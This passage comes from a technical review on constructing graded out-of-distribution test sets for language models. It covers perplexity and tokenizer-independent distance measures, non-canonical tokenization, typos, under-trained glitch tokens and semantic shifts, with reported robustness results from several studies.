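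They first checked perplexity against n-gram counts. For OLMo 7B Instruct, the average perplexity of each version of True-False had a correlation of −0.69 with the log-average count of its six-token runs in Dolma. This correlation supports using perplexity as a rough proxy, but it leaves about half of the variation unexplained. Each data point is also the average of a whole data set (there seem to have been 12), so the check does not show that perplexity can rank individual prompts, which a graded test set requires.

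On the unaltered True-False statements, all three methods reached an AUROC of at least 0.96 with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. AUROC fell as perplexity rose. Haller and colleagues summarise each decline by the slope of a straight line fitted to AUROC against average perplexity, so a more negative slope means a faster decline. The table gives their slopes for the non-linear classifier, with standard errors.

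| Model | True-False | TruthfulQA | OpenBookQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.07 ± 0.07 | −0.10 ± 0.19 | −0.05 ± 0.08 | 0.29 ± 0.29 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.17 ± 0.07 | −0.44 ± 0.14 | −0.17 ± 0.21 | 0.08 ± 0.68 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.71 ± 0.06 | −0.78 ± 0.13 | −0.44 ± 0.05 | −0.47 ± 0.06 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.45 ± 0.08 | −0.75 ± 0.17 | −0.73 ± 0.15 | −1.30 ± 0.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.43 ± 0.07 | −0.46 ± 0.16 | −0.77 ± 0.23 | −1.76 ± 0.56 |
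| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.53 ± 0.34 | −2.22 ± 0.92 | −1.77 ± 0.75 | −5.30 ± 1.54 |
| OLMo 7B Base | −1.45 ± 0.18 | −0.45 ± 0.13 | −0.47 ± 0.15 | −0.40 ± 0.17 |
| OLMo 7B Instruct | −1.37 ± 0.17 | −0.38 ± 0.09 | −0.50 ± 0.19 | −0.49 ± 0.24 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.68 ± 0.15 | −0.54 ± 0.17 | −0.66 ± 0.23 | −1.66 ± 0.49 |
| OLMo 2 13B | −0.62 ± 0.20 | −0.63 ± 0.29 | −0.50 ± 0.30 | −1.20 ± 0.85 |

Of the 40 slopes, 38 are negative, but their sizes are harder to interpret. The researchers call them standardized slopes, but in a regression with one predictor, a slope standardized in the usual way equals the correlation and cannot be below −1. Several of these slopes are below −1, so they must depend on the range of perplexities that each model produced. If the same typos raise one model's perplexity only slightly, that model gets a steeper slope for the same loss of AUROC. This could explain part of the extreme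 result for Llama 3.1 70B, which the researchers describe as the least robust model.

Comparisons between methods on the same model are safer, because the perplexities are the same. On True-False, the 70B model's slope was −1.53 with the non-linear classifier and −0.37 with P(True). The 8B model's slope was somewhat steeper with P(True) (−0.64) than with the classifier (−0.43). So whether larger models seem more brittle depends on the method.

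A flat slope is not always a good sign. With the linear classifier, Gemma 3 4B had a slope of 0.00 and a standard error of 0.00 on all four data sets. The most likely explanation is that this classifier never learned to separate the statements, so its AUROC had no room to fall. Haller and colleagues left Llama 3.2 1B out of their comparison of model sizes for a similar reason, since its AUROC started at 0.59.

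For the MMLU questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly, AUROC was higher overall than for the full set but fell at least as steeply (with the non-linear classifier, the slope was −0.67, against −0.53 for the full set). Choosing base items that the model gets right therefore does not guarantee that its internal representation of them is stable.

They also found that subjects with lower perplexity were not more robust. World history had an average perplexity of 8.5 and a slope of −2.04, while electrical engineering had a perplexity of 19.3 and a slope of −0.20. But the history questions are more than ten times as long. A few typos barely change the average perplexity of a long passage, so even a small loss of AUROC produces a steep slope. Electrical engineering also started at an AUROC of only 0.64, which left little room for a decline. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that familiarity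 with a subject doesn't help.

### Where the common scale breaks

For typos, punctuation noise and Yoda word order, AUROC fell roughly in proportion to the rise in perplexity. But with Llama 3.1 8B on True-False, translating the statements into French reduced AUROC more than perplexity would predict, without measurably raising perplexity. Sorting the versions by perplexity would have put the French statements next to the unaltered English ones, at the "in-distribution" end. Negation was also a partial exception, as it left perplexity and both activation classifiers unaffected but made P(True) noticeably less accurate.

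The translation result has at least two possible explanations. French and Spanish are common on the web, so the translations may have been familiar text, with the model less able to separate true from false in those languages. The result may also be an artefact of averaging over tokens. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) explains that a tokenizer cuts text in a less familiar language into smaller pieces. This spreads the model's total uncertainty over more tokens and lowers the perplexity, even if the model knows the language no better. In its experiments with 50 small models, covering ten languages and five vocabulary sizes, perplexity had a correlation of −0.93 with the number of tokens. Haller and colleagues did not separate the two explanations, and machine translation errors may also have contributed.

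The same artefact is a serious problem for token-level shifts. Suppose a model gives each of the ten canonical tokens in the Surat question a probability of 0.1. The perplexity is 10. If the question is split into 38 single characters and each gets a probability of 0.3, the perplexity falls to 3.3, which makes the unfamiliar tokenization look more ordinary than the canonical one. The total surprisal, which is the sum of −log₂ of the probabilities without dividing by the number of tokens, rises from 33 bits to 66.

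*Apples to Apples?* recommends this total for comparing texts with the same meaning. The total was the only one of six measures whose ranking of languages did not depend significantly on the number of tokens, characters or bytes. It therefore suits token-level shifts, which don't change the meaning, but not the lighthouse story, where it would rise simply because the prompt is longer.

### Likelihood and confidence

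That no single score suits every shift was already apparent in 2021, when *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* compared two scores on 14 pairs of data sets. The first, a likelihood score, was the perplexity of a small GPT-2 model fine-tuned on the in-distribution data. The second was the confidence of a classifier trained on the same data, meaning the highest probability it gave to any class. AUROC here shows how well each score separates out-of-distribution texts from in-distribution ones. Four of the pairs show the pattern:

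| In-distribution data | Out-of-distribution data | Type of shift in the paper | Likelihood | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, five most common topics | News, other topics | Semantic | 0.602 | 0.789 |
| Encyclopedia entries, four classes | Entries from other classes | Semantic | 0.754 | 0.888 |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | Business reviews (Yelp) | Background | 0.987 | 0.575 |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | Sentence pairs (RTE) | Background | 0.680 | 0.765 |

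"Semantic" here means new classes. Confidence did better on both semantic pairs, and likelihood did better on 11 of the 12 background pairs, all except the pair of MNLI and RTE. The proposed explanation is that a classifier learns only the features that distinguish its classes and so ignores a change of style, while a language model responds to every feature of a text. Two pairs are weak evidence for the semantic result, and both models are tiny by current standards.

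A more basic drawback of using confidence to measure distance is that it largely reflects how difficult a text is for the classifier. The film-review classifier was 93.8% accurate on its own data and 94.4% accurate on Yelp, so its confidence stayed high and did not reveal the shift. Grading test items by confidence would bring back the circularity of defining OOD by performance.

The likelihood score also failed in ways that affect test design. On sentence pairs from earlier work with "and true is true" added five times, its AUROC was 0.196, far below chance, because language models give repeated text a high probability. On sentence pairs with a misspelled word, it scored 0.439, no better than guessing, because perplexity varies so much between ordinary sentences that it hides the effect of a single typo. Comparing each shifted item with its base item removes most of that variation, and a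 graded test set makes this possible because every shifted item has a base item.

### Vocabulary, structure and meaning

Another approach is to split the distance into parts. *Characterizing and Measuring Linguistic Dataset Drift* (2023) proposes three:

- Vocabulary drift is the average of −log p(w) over a text's content words, where p(w) is a word's frequency among the content words of the reference. "The dog was happy" and "The beagle was ecstatic" differ greatly on this measure despite their similar meaning.

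- Structural drift replaces each word with its part of speech and measures how badly a model of five-tag sequences, built from the reference, predicts the result. "Yesterday, I was surprised by a dog" and "Usually, she is recognized by the audience" are close on this measure.

- Semantic drift measures whether the same word is used differently, such as "sick" for "ill" and for "very cool". It compares the embeddings of each content word that the text and the reference share.

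The researchers tested these measures on classifiers of product reviews and of sentence pairs. They fitted a model to predict from the three drifts whether a classifier would get an example right, then applied it to other product categories, later years and other kinds of text. Using the three drifts together reduced the error in predicting a data set's accuracy by 15% to 48%, compared with assuming no change in accuracy. The drifts were much worse at identifying which individual examples the classifier would get wrong, with an AUROC between 0.53 and 0.60. Embedding distances from the fine-tuned classifier were better at this, with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.83, but on two of the three tasks they predicted overall accuracy worse than assuming no change did.

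The three drifts are therefore most useful for describing a whole level of a test. For example, they can show that a set of Yoda sentences differs from its base items in structure but hardly at all in vocabulary. They are less suited to the lighthouse item. Vocabulary drift scores each word separately, so it doesn't measure how unusual the combination of a parrot, postcards and the Moon is. The sentences have ordinary grammar and the words have their usual meanings, so all three scores could be low for a scenario that nobody has written about.

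### Comparing distances between models

Raw perplexities cannot support a claim that an item is further from one model's training data than from another's if the models use different tokenizers. Suppose two models predict the Surat question equally well, each giving it a total surprisal of 40 bits. If one model's tokenizer splits the question into 10 tokens, the average is 4 bits per token and the perplexity is 2⁴ = 16. If the other's splits it into 20 tokens, the average is 2 bits per token and the perplexity is 2² = 4.

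The usual remedy is bits per byte, which divides the total surprisal by the length of the text in bytes. The question is 38 bytes long, so both models score 40/38 = 1.05. However, *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) shows that this only partly removes the tokenizer's effect. It considers untrained models that give every token in the vocabulary the same probability. These models have learned nothing, so a measure independent of the tokenizer would score them equally. Their perplexity equals the size of their vocabulary, so it varies between models. Their bits per byte vary as well, because a larger vocabulary means fewer tokens per byte but more bits per token, and the two effects don't cancel. On English web text, a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens scored best.

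Schaeffer and Koyejo also prove that the problem has no complete solution. If two tokenizers lead untrained models to make different predictions, no measure can meet three conditions at once: giving its best score only to the true distribution, giving equal scores to equal predictions, and giving equal scores to untrained models. Bits per byte meets the first two conditions but not the third. It still allows a fair comparison of how many bits models need to encode a given text, but it does not isolate how familiar the text is.

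For a graded test set, it is usually enough to know how unusual an item is relative to each model's own baseline. *Ask a Local* (2025), a method for detecting false statements by comparing several specialised models, rescales each model's perplexities so that the question's words have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A tester could instead use the base items to set the mean and standard deviation. A score of 3 would then mean that an item's perplexity is three standard deviations above the model's average for base items. Rescaling does not correct for a change in the number of tokens between an item and its base item, so it suits typos and unusual wording better than split words.

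The table matches the measures to the four categories of shift.

| Category | Suitable measures | Measures that can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Token-level shift | Number of edits or extra tokens; rise in total surprisal over the base item | Perplexity, when the number of tokens changes; embedding distance, which is zero if only the tokenization changes |
| Semantic shift | Embedding distance from the closest texts in the reference, after reading the matches | N-gram novelty, which is also high for a plain paraphrase; vocabulary drift, which ignores combinations of words |
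| Factual shift | Corpus search for the name or claim; date of the event relative to the training cutoff | Log-average n-gram count, which common wording dominates; embedding distance, which may barely change with an altered fact |
| Hybrid shift | A separate measure for each of the combined shifts | One perplexity for the whole item |

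## Building token-level shifts

A tester can build a token-level shift by splitting the same string into different tokens, misspelling some of its words, or including tokens that rarely appeared in the model's training data. Only the first method leaves every character in place, which makes it the cleanest comparison, although it is also the least like anything a user would type.

### Cutting the same string differently

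A tester can get non-canonical tokenizations from a byte-pair tokenizer by skipping some of its merges. BPE-dropout, which developers first used to vary training data, skips each merge with probability p. Suppose a tokenizer builds "cat" by merging "a" and "t" into "at", then "c" and "at" into "cat". With p = 0.1, it makes both merges 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and produces the single token "cat". It stops at "c" and "at" 9% of the time, and at three single letters 10% of the time. Setting p to 0 gives the canonical tokenization, and setting it to 1 gives single characters.

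Length ratio, the number of tokens divided by the number in the canonical tokenization, is a better label for a level than p, because the same p can split one prompt heavily and another lightly. Zheng and colleagues generated tokenizations with p from 0.1 to 0.9 and then sorted them by length ratio. The Surat question has about 10 canonical tokens and 38 characters, so its ratio can range from 1 to about 3.8. Its levels might be set at 10, 15, 20, 30 and 38 tokens.

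Uniform sampling, in which every valid tokenization is equally likely, takes more care. "Cat" has three tokenizations in the example above, but choosing "c" or "cat" as the first piece with equal probability would leave the word whole half the time. Zheng and colleagues' algorithm weights each piece by the number of ways to finish the word after it. There are two ways after "c" and one after "cat", so the algorithm picks "c" two-thirds of the time, and each tokenization is equally likely. Uniform sampling suits a single "random" condition better than a ladder because it rarely produces mild cuts. A long word has many tokenizations that split it into several pieces and few that leave it nearly whole.

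"Random" tokenization also means different things in different papers. Zheng and colleagues only split canonical tokens into smaller ones. In *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) sampled from all valid tokenizations, so a token could cross a canonical boundary. If the canonical tokens were "light" and "house", their method could also produce "lighth" and "ouse", provided both were in the vocabulary. The single-character condition is the same in both papers.

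The control is the same prompt in its canonical tokens. The string is identical byte for byte, so there is no need to check that its meaning survived. Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, prefer retokenization to typos and paraphrases for this reason. Ghosh and Jyothi retokenized the whole user prompt, including the instruction and the answer options, but left the system prompt and the special tokens unchanged. This is sensible because a model that can't tell where the user's turn begins may fail for reasons unrelated to the question. They also drew five random tokenizations and averaged the results, because a single draw may be unusually easy or hard.

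The method requires sending token numbers straight to the model. A chatbot service that accepts only text will run its own tokenizer and undo the cut, and typing spaces between the letters does not solve this, because it changes the string. This restriction is probably why Zheng and colleagues and Ghosh and Jyothi tested only open models, none larger than 14 billion parameters. The method also assumes that non-canonical tokens are new to the model, which is not always true. Zheng and colleagues note that the developers of DeepSeek V3 randomly split some tokens made of several punctuation marks during training, so a few such cuts are in-distribution for that model.

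### How much accuracy survives

Zheng and colleagues tested three instruction-tuned models on 20 English benchmarks and reported retention, which is accuracy on recut prompts as a percentage of accuracy on canonical ones. Ghosh and Jyothi tested three models on six tasks in 27 languages and reported the percentage lost, which is converted to retention in the table.

| Source | Model | Random cuts | Single characters |
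|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, English | Qwen 2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| | OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |
| Ghosh and Jyothi, 27 languages | Qwen3 8B | 88.6% | 83.9% |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2% | 59.0% |
| | Gemma 3 12B | 90.1% | 79.1% |

The results in the top rows are surprisingly good, given that training contained almost nothing like these prompts. On WikidataQA, a set of short factual questions similar to the one about Surat, Qwen 2.5 answered 81.2% correctly in canonical tokens and 72.2% in single characters. OLMo 2 fell from 73.2% to 41.0% on the same questions. Accuracy tended to fall as the length ratio rose, so the ratio is a reasonable basis for ordering levels.

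Retention makes weak models look better than they are on multiple-choice tests. OLMo 2 scored 85.4% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions that mostly have four options, and 36.4% when the prompt was split into single characters, so its retention is 43%. But guessing alone would score about 25%, so OLMo 2 kept only 11.4 of the 60.4 points it had scored above chance, or 19%. Testers who use multiple-choice items should subtract the guessing score before comparing levels.

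The two papers report opposite effects of task format. Zheng and colleagues found higher retention on short-answer tasks than on multiple-choice ones for all three models (for Llama, 90.3% against 85.6% with random cuts). They suggest that a model writing out an answer produces canonical tokens, which then help it continue. Ghosh and Jyothi report that short-answer tasks were more sensitive. Their figures only partly support this, since with single characters Gemma lost an average of 17% on short-answer tasks and 23% on multiple-choice ones.

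The choice of tasks probably explains much of the conflict. Ghosh and Jyothi had only two short-answer tasks, and one was MGSM, a set of translated school maths problems. In Zheng and colleagues' results, every model also lost more on the English version of those problems than on the average short-answer task. Guessing also keeps multiple-choice accuracy from falling as far, which makes that format look more robust and would push results towards Ghosh and Jyothi's finding. The direct way to check would be to test the same questions in both formats, which neither study did. Until someone does, the safest course is to keep one format throughout a ladder.

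Language makes a larger difference than format. With text split into single characters, Llama 3.1 8B kept 79.4% of its accuracy in English and 59.0% across the 27 languages, though the tasks also differed. Ghosh and Jyothi found that models were more sensitive in languages that the tokenizer already cuts into many pieces per word. In extreme cases, the tokenizer cuts the text so finely that it can hardly be split further. An average Gujarati sentence has only about 13 valid tokenizations under Qwen3's tokenizer, compared with about 10⁶⁰ under Gemma's. On multiple-choice science questions in Gujarati, splitting the text into single characters lowered Qwen3's accuracy from 54.3% to 52.8% and Gemma's from 60.8% to 50.3%. Qwen3's tokens barely changed, so its small loss is not evidence of robustness. Ghosh and Jyothi left such languages out of their main analysis. A tester working outside English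 should check how far the length ratio can rise before building any levels.

A recut prompt also has more tokens, and the added length alone might lower accuracy. Ghosh and Jyothi therefore kept only the tokenizations whose length was within 5% of the canonical one. Most of the accuracy gap remained in many languages. Hungarian, for instance, still fell from 78.9% to 71.1%, so the position of the cuts matters apart from length. In English the gap almost vanished (88.0% to 87.9%), but this result is harder to interpret. A tokenization can stay within the 5% limit by splitting only one token in twenty, so the English prompts may have been nearly unchanged.

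### When an unfamiliar cut helps

Zheng and colleagues also built four tasks on which Llama 3.1 8B did better with non-canonical tokens.

| Task | Alternative tokenization | Canonical | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count a letter in a word | Single characters | 66.5% | 73.5% |
| Find words whose initials spell a given string | Single characters | 49.7% | 57.4% |
| Choose the right description of a program | Single characters | 68.6% | 82.9% |
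| Add or subtract ten-digit numbers | Groups of three digits from the right | 36.5% | 70.2% |

The arithmetic result comes from how the digits are grouped. Llama's tokenizer groups them in threes from the left, so it splits 1000000 into "100", "000" and "0". Grouping from the right gives "1", "000" and "000", as in 1,000,000, so the last group always holds the hundreds, tens and ones, the group before it holds the thousands, and so on.

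Splitting text into single characters does not always help with spelling tasks. It lowered all three models' scores by 5.7 to 15.3 points on CUTE, an existing benchmark of spelling and letter-swapping exercises that was one of the 20 in the main experiment. A tester therefore cannot assume that splitting will help or hurt when the answer depends on letters or digits, so such questions belong in a separate set.

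### Where the robustness comes from

Models acquire this robustness during post-training. Zheng and colleagues tested versions of OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 (built on Llama) from each training stage on prompts split into single-character tokens. The base models wrote near-gibberish, with words like "Yoou" and "haviin". The models answered fluently after supervised fine-tuning, and later stages brought smaller improvements.

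The researchers then fine-tuned a small Llama base model several times, changing one part of the procedure each time. The fully fine-tuned model scored 0.786 on spelling, which means 78.6% of the words in its replies were on a list of 10,000 common English words. The score was 0.07 when the model was fine-tuned without the markers that separate the user's turn from the reply. It was 0.18 when the markers were kept but the instruction and response were replaced with ordinary text cut in two. The model apparently has to learn that the prompt and the reply are written by two different people.

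A further experiment suggests why. Llama 3.1 8B could repeat a word from its non-canonical tokens about as well before post-training (90.8%) as after it (92.0%). But when the researchers showed either version a correctly spelled word in non-canonical tokens beside a real misspelling and asked which was misspelled, it scored close to chance (48.2% before post-training and 55.8% after). Both versions therefore recognise the word but treat it as misspelled. A base model continues a text in the same style, so it produces more bad spelling, while a post-trained model answers in its own style. This means gibberish from a base model is not evidence that it misread the prompt. Comparing the probabilities it gives to "India" and "Pakistan" would be a fairer test.

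Jain and colleagues also tested OLMo 2 7B throughout pretraining, using HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Its success on both recut and canonical prompts rose slowly during pretraining and jumped at supervised fine-tuning. They conclude that robustness follows general ability and is not a separate skill. Zheng and colleagues' three models fit that view, since the strongest was also the most robust. Ghosh and Jyothi's do not fit it well, because Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B had almost the same average accuracy on canonical prompts (63.9% and 64.7%), but on prompts cut into single characters Llama lost 41% of its accuracy and Qwen3 lost 16%. Ability helps within a family of models (Qwen3 became somewhat more robust from 4 to 14 billion parameters), but a model's score on canonical prompts is a poor predictor of its score on recut prompts, so the tester has to measure the latter directly.

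### Misspelling the words

Typos are more realistic than re-tokenizing the same text, but they change several things at once. "Country" is probably a single token, while "coutnry" needs several, so a misspelled prompt has both new characters and new token boundaries. Its meaning may also change.

*At the Edge of Understanding* limits the damage by making only one change to each selected word and keeping its length the same. It swaps two neighbouring letters, replaces a letter with one from a nearby key, or alters the capitals. It leaves numerals unchanged, because nobody could recover the right number from a wrong digit. Names need similar protection, because a badly misspelled "Surat" may no longer identify any city. The item would then be a factual shift with the wrong answer key. *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos* (2026) uses the MulTypo generator,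 which also inserts and deletes letters, at rates of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7.

One control is the correctly spelled question. A second would keep the correct spelling but split the word into as many tokens as the misspelled version. If the model does as badly on this second control as on the typo, the extra tokens are enough to explain the failure. If it does worse on the typo, the wrong letters matter too.

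Jain and colleagues gave OLMo 2 7B many versions of each programming problem, either misspelled or with the same text split into different tokens. They counted a problem as solved if at least one version led to a correct program. The model solved more problems with the misspelled versions at every number of attempts. Jain and colleagues infer that much of the effect of typos comes from the changed text, since changing the tokens alone did not have the same effect. This inference assumes the two changes were about equally strong, which is hard to establish, and splitting the text differently may have done more damage.

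### The typo-free model and the energy score

*At the Edge of Understanding* studied how typos affect a model's activations, using a small model with 25 million parameters trained on typo-free stories. Each character is a separate token in this model, so typos can't change the token boundaries.

The tool was a sparse autoencoder, a second, simpler network that learns to describe activations as a combination of a few parts. For each token, the model under study produces a list of 512 numbers, x. The autoencoder converts x into a much longer list, z, and then tries to rebuild x from it:

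z = ReLU(Wx + b),  x̂ = Dz

Here W, b and D are numbers that the autoencoder learns, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training minimises the error in the rebuilt list plus a penalty on the total size of z:

loss = ‖x − Dz‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

The penalty pushes most entries of z to zero, so only a few, called features, are active for any token. Researchers can often match a feature to a recognisable concept, but this experiment does not depend on that.

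The researchers trained the autoencoder on activations from clean stories, then gave the model misspelled ones. The number of active features rose almost linearly with the share of misspelled words, and was nearly 30% higher than for clean text when every word had a typo. The paper calls the extra features spurious concepts, which goes somewhat beyond what the count alone shows.

An unusual input may activate more features, or the autoencoder may rebuild its activations badly. The energy score combines the two:

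F(x) = ‖x − Dz‖² / s + Σ zᵢ log( (1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ )

The first term is the rebuilding error divided by s, the median error in training. The second term gives rarer features more weight, where pᵢ is the share of training examples on which feature i was active. A feature active on 1% of examples has a weight of log 99, or about 4.6, and one active on half of them has a weight of 0.

Clean stories had a mean energy of 527.9, and the same stories with typos in half their words had 568.7. The energy score separates misspelled stories from clean ones better when more words have typos, with an AUROC of 0.999 at 80% of words and 0.815 at 20%. The Mahalanobis distance, an older measure of how far activations lie from the training average, had AUROCs of 0.982 and 0.762 at the same typo rates.

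A tester who added the typos already knows how many there are, so the score is more useful for comparing typos with other shifts. Passages from Shakespeare had a mean energy of 600.4 in the same small model, and more modern poetry had 558.0. By this measure, Shakespeare is further from the training stories than a story with typos in every other word, which seems about right for a model trained only on simple stories. In Llama 3.1 8B, the scores of clean and misspelled stories overlapped more. The researchers think this is because Llama's training data already contained many typos. Energy scores from different models are on different scales, and the method requires a suitable autoencoder and access to the activations.

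### Equal steps in noise, unequal steps in effect

The same researchers then put typos into 0, 5, 25, 35, 50 and 75% of the words in MMLU exam questions. They left the instructions clean and averaged the results over five random sets of typos. GPT-4o mini scored 82.1% on clean questions, 74.9% with typos in 5% of the words, and 68.8% with typos in 75%, so more than half of the drop had occurred by the 5% rate. GPT-5-thinking-nano, a small reasoning model, fell from 91.3% on clean questions to 86.5% at the 5% rate, even though its written reasoning usually suggested that it had noticed the typos.

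If a tester puts typos in 0, 25, 50 and 75% of the words, the first increase would have a large effect and the later ones small effects. Rates such as 0, 2, 5, 15 and 75% might spread the effect more evenly, but the tester would have to find suitable values by trial on a separate set of questions.

The drop at that first step is suspiciously large, however. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 66.7% to 51.0% with typos in just 5% of the words, about one word in a twenty-word question. One possible cause is memorisation. MMLU has been online for years, and a model that has partly memorised a question may fail when a single word changes. The researchers repeated the test on MMLU-CF, a version designed to exclude questions that could have been in the models' training data. There, typos in 75% of the words lowered Llama's score by 7.4 points, less than half the drop that 5% caused on the original. GPT-4o mini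 lost 5.8 points instead of 13.3. The paper reasonably concludes that memorisation isn't the whole explanation, but it could well be a large part of it.

A fault in the typo program could also produce a sudden drop at the first step. For example, if the program removed the line breaks between answer options, it would make every misspelled question harder, however few typos the question had. The proper baseline is the clean question run through the same program with the typo rate set to zero.

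Other work finds smaller losses. *Brittlebench* reports that typos lowered Claude Opus 4.5's MMLU score by about 2%. Step-by-step reasoning reduced this model's average loss from typos, deleted words and extra spaces only slightly, from 2.8 to 2.4 points. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) tested six models on French text and found that heavy keyboard typos lowered scores by between 0.9 and 4.0 points. The studies add typos at different rates and in different ways, so the figures are not directly comparable, but a loss of 15 points from one typo in twenty words looks exceptional. Claude Opus 4.5 dates from 2025, and the strongest models of late 2026 may lose less.

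Accuracy does not always fall as typos increase. *LANTERN* (2026) found a steady decline on MMLU as the typo rate rose, and *Brittlebench* found a mostly steady one in two large open models. But in the French study, Gemma 3 27B lost less accuracy with heavy typos than with light ones. Its negative log-likelihood, which rises when a model gives the right answer a lower probability, still rose. A small reversal in accuracy may be due to chance, and also recording the probability of the right answer, where the model provides it, can reveal a decline that accuracy misses.

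### Tokens the model hardly met

Recutting and misspelling both rearrange tokens that the model learned in training. A vocabulary may also contain tokens that appeared rarely or never in the model's training data. These are often called glitch tokens because they can make a model produce garbled or unrelated text. The best-known example is " SolidGoldMagikarp".

Under-trained tokens exist because developers build the tokenizer before training the model, often from a different, smaller body of text. If a username appears thousands of times in that text, the tokenizer gives it its own token. If the username is missing from the model's training data, the model never learns to handle that token. The tokenizer also builds long tokens by merging shorter ones, which stay in the vocabulary even if they rarely appear alone. GPT-2's vocabulary, for example, has a token for " TheNitromeFan" and still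 contains the shorter " TheNitrome", which hardly ever appears by itself.

*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) offers good evidence that tokens can end up under-trained when a model and its tokenizer are trained on different text. GPT-NeoX 20B, which was trained on the same collection of text as its tokenizer, had 10 confirmed under-trained tokens among 993 candidates. OLMo 7B, which uses the same tokenizer but was trained on other data, had 178.

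They find such tokens from the model's weights. For each token, a model stores a list of numbers, the token's embedding, which it looks up whenever the token appears. Training adjusts the embedding only when the token occurs in the input, so the embedding of an unused token stays close to its small starting values or shrinks towards zero. Tokens with unusually small embeddings are therefore suspects. (Some models use the same embeddings to choose their output, and training then changes all of them at every step. For these models, Land and Bartolo look for embeddings that resemble those of tokens known to be unused.)

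They take the most suspicious 2% of the vocabulary and test each token with repetitive prompts that should make the model write it again. If the token's probability stays below 1% on every prompt, they count it as confirmed. Confirmed tokens usually make up between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary. To check how many tokens they miss by testing only the top 2%, they tested almost all of OLMo's tokens. Of the 191 that met the criterion, 175 were in the top 2%.

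In OLMo, whose training corpus is public, the embeddings correlated strongly with how often each token occurred in training, from the rarest tokens to the most common. A tester can therefore build a graded test set that runs from common tokens through rare ones to practically unseen ones. If the corpus is public, the tester can count occurrences directly. For models with open weights but no public corpus, the embeddings can serve as a substitute.

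The same string cut into ordinary tokens is a simple and unusually good control. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses this as a repair. One of its examples is "fortawesome", a name connected with a library of web icons. A model that received the name as one token described a game about building forts, but it gave the relevant answer when the name was split into ordinary tokens.

If developers delete the merge that creates a glitch token, they also break good tokens that depend on it. The token "rastructure" is a glitch token in one Qwen model, but the model's tokenizer can't build "Infrastructure" without it. In two models that Tang and colleagues tried, deleting the merges for all glitch tokens left more faulty tokens than before. *GlitchPatch* doesn't change the tokenizer and substitutes other tokens only where a known glitch token appears in the prompt. For each glitch token,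 it ranks the possible replacements with a score that takes little compute, tries the best eight in full prompts, and confirms the winner on prompts it has not yet used.

This fixed 85.1% of glitch tokens across ten models, compared with 70.7% for the best earlier repair. The earlier repairs all alter the model's weights or activations. Undoing only the last merge of each token fixed about 40% in three of the models, so how a token is split matters here too.

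These percentages cover a much broader class of tokens than Land and Bartolo's. Tang and colleagues call a token a glitch if the model fails to repeat it, spell it or count its characters. By that definition, 17.2% of Llama 3.1 8B's vocabulary is glitch tokens. Land and Bartolo, using a narrower definition, confirmed 556 in Llama 3 8B, or 0.4% of a vocabulary of the same size. Many models miscount the letters of common words, so the narrower definition is better for testing unfamiliar tokens.

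Under-trained tokens are mostly scraps of usernames and code, so they don't fit naturally into the question about Surat. They suit tasks about the string itself, such as copying it or completing a program that contains it. They may also be hard to find in current commercial models, whose embeddings are private. Tang and colleagues cite user reports of odd behaviour in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, but the GPT-6 report describes a model that repeated itself endlessly, which can have causes other than under-trained tokens.

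### What a wrong answer can mean

If a model gives the right country for Surat when the prompt is split into canonical tokens, but the wrong one when the same string is split into single characters, its answer depends on surface form. The failure is not evidence that the model lacks the knowledge or cannot reason. Typos support the same conclusion less firmly, because the tester also has to show that a reader could still recover the question.

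This applies to ordinary scores too. Llama 3.1 8B got 36.5% of ten-digit sums right on canonical prompts, and regrouping the digits nearly doubled that score without any training. Much of the original failure therefore came from how the tokenizer split the numbers rather than from an inability to do arithmetic. Success is equally limited as evidence. A model that answers "India" at every level of the ladder can read badly split text, but that doesn't show how it would handle an unusual scenario or an invented city.

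To find where the reading went wrong, a tester can have the model copy out the shifted question in a separate conversation. If the model writes "Surat" correctly but still answers "Pakistan", it recovered the words but failed to use them. If it writes "Surah", it misread the name. The conversation should be separate because a model that has just copied out the question has a canonical version in its context and may answer from that.

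## Building semantic shifts

A semantic shift keeps the spelling normal and the tokens canonical, so misspellings or unusual tokenization can't explain a model's failure. It is hard to keep the correct answer the same, because a strange enough sentence can change the question's meaning or make it meaningless. A typo in "which" doesn't create this problem in a question about where Surat is.

The table shows five methods applied to the Surat question, ordered roughly from mildest to strongest. In the first four rows, the unchanged base item comes after the story.

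| Method | Test item | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Uncommon topic | A bryologist files moss samples by country. The next sample comes from Surat. | India |
| Improbable event | A clerk sorts postcards by country on a roller coaster. The next card shows Surat. | India |
| Impossible event | A clerk sorts postcards by country on the surface of the Sun. The next card shows Surat. | India |
| Inconceivable event | A clerk sorts postcards by country inside a square root. The next card shows Surat. | India |
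| Familiar pattern in a new domain | Take one city, Surat. Stir in the name of its country. Serve the country's name on its own. | India |
| Invented word | France, Japan and Brazil are plonders. In which plonder is the city of Surat? | India |
| No coherent meaning | In which teaspoon is the sleeve of Surat? | None; the model should point out that the question makes no sense |

Even the item with the inconceivable event still has an answer, because the strange content is all in the background. An item loses its answer when strange words replace the part that specifies what to look up, as in the last row. The invented-word item would also lose its answer without its opening sentence, because "plonder" could then mean a country, a state or a continent.

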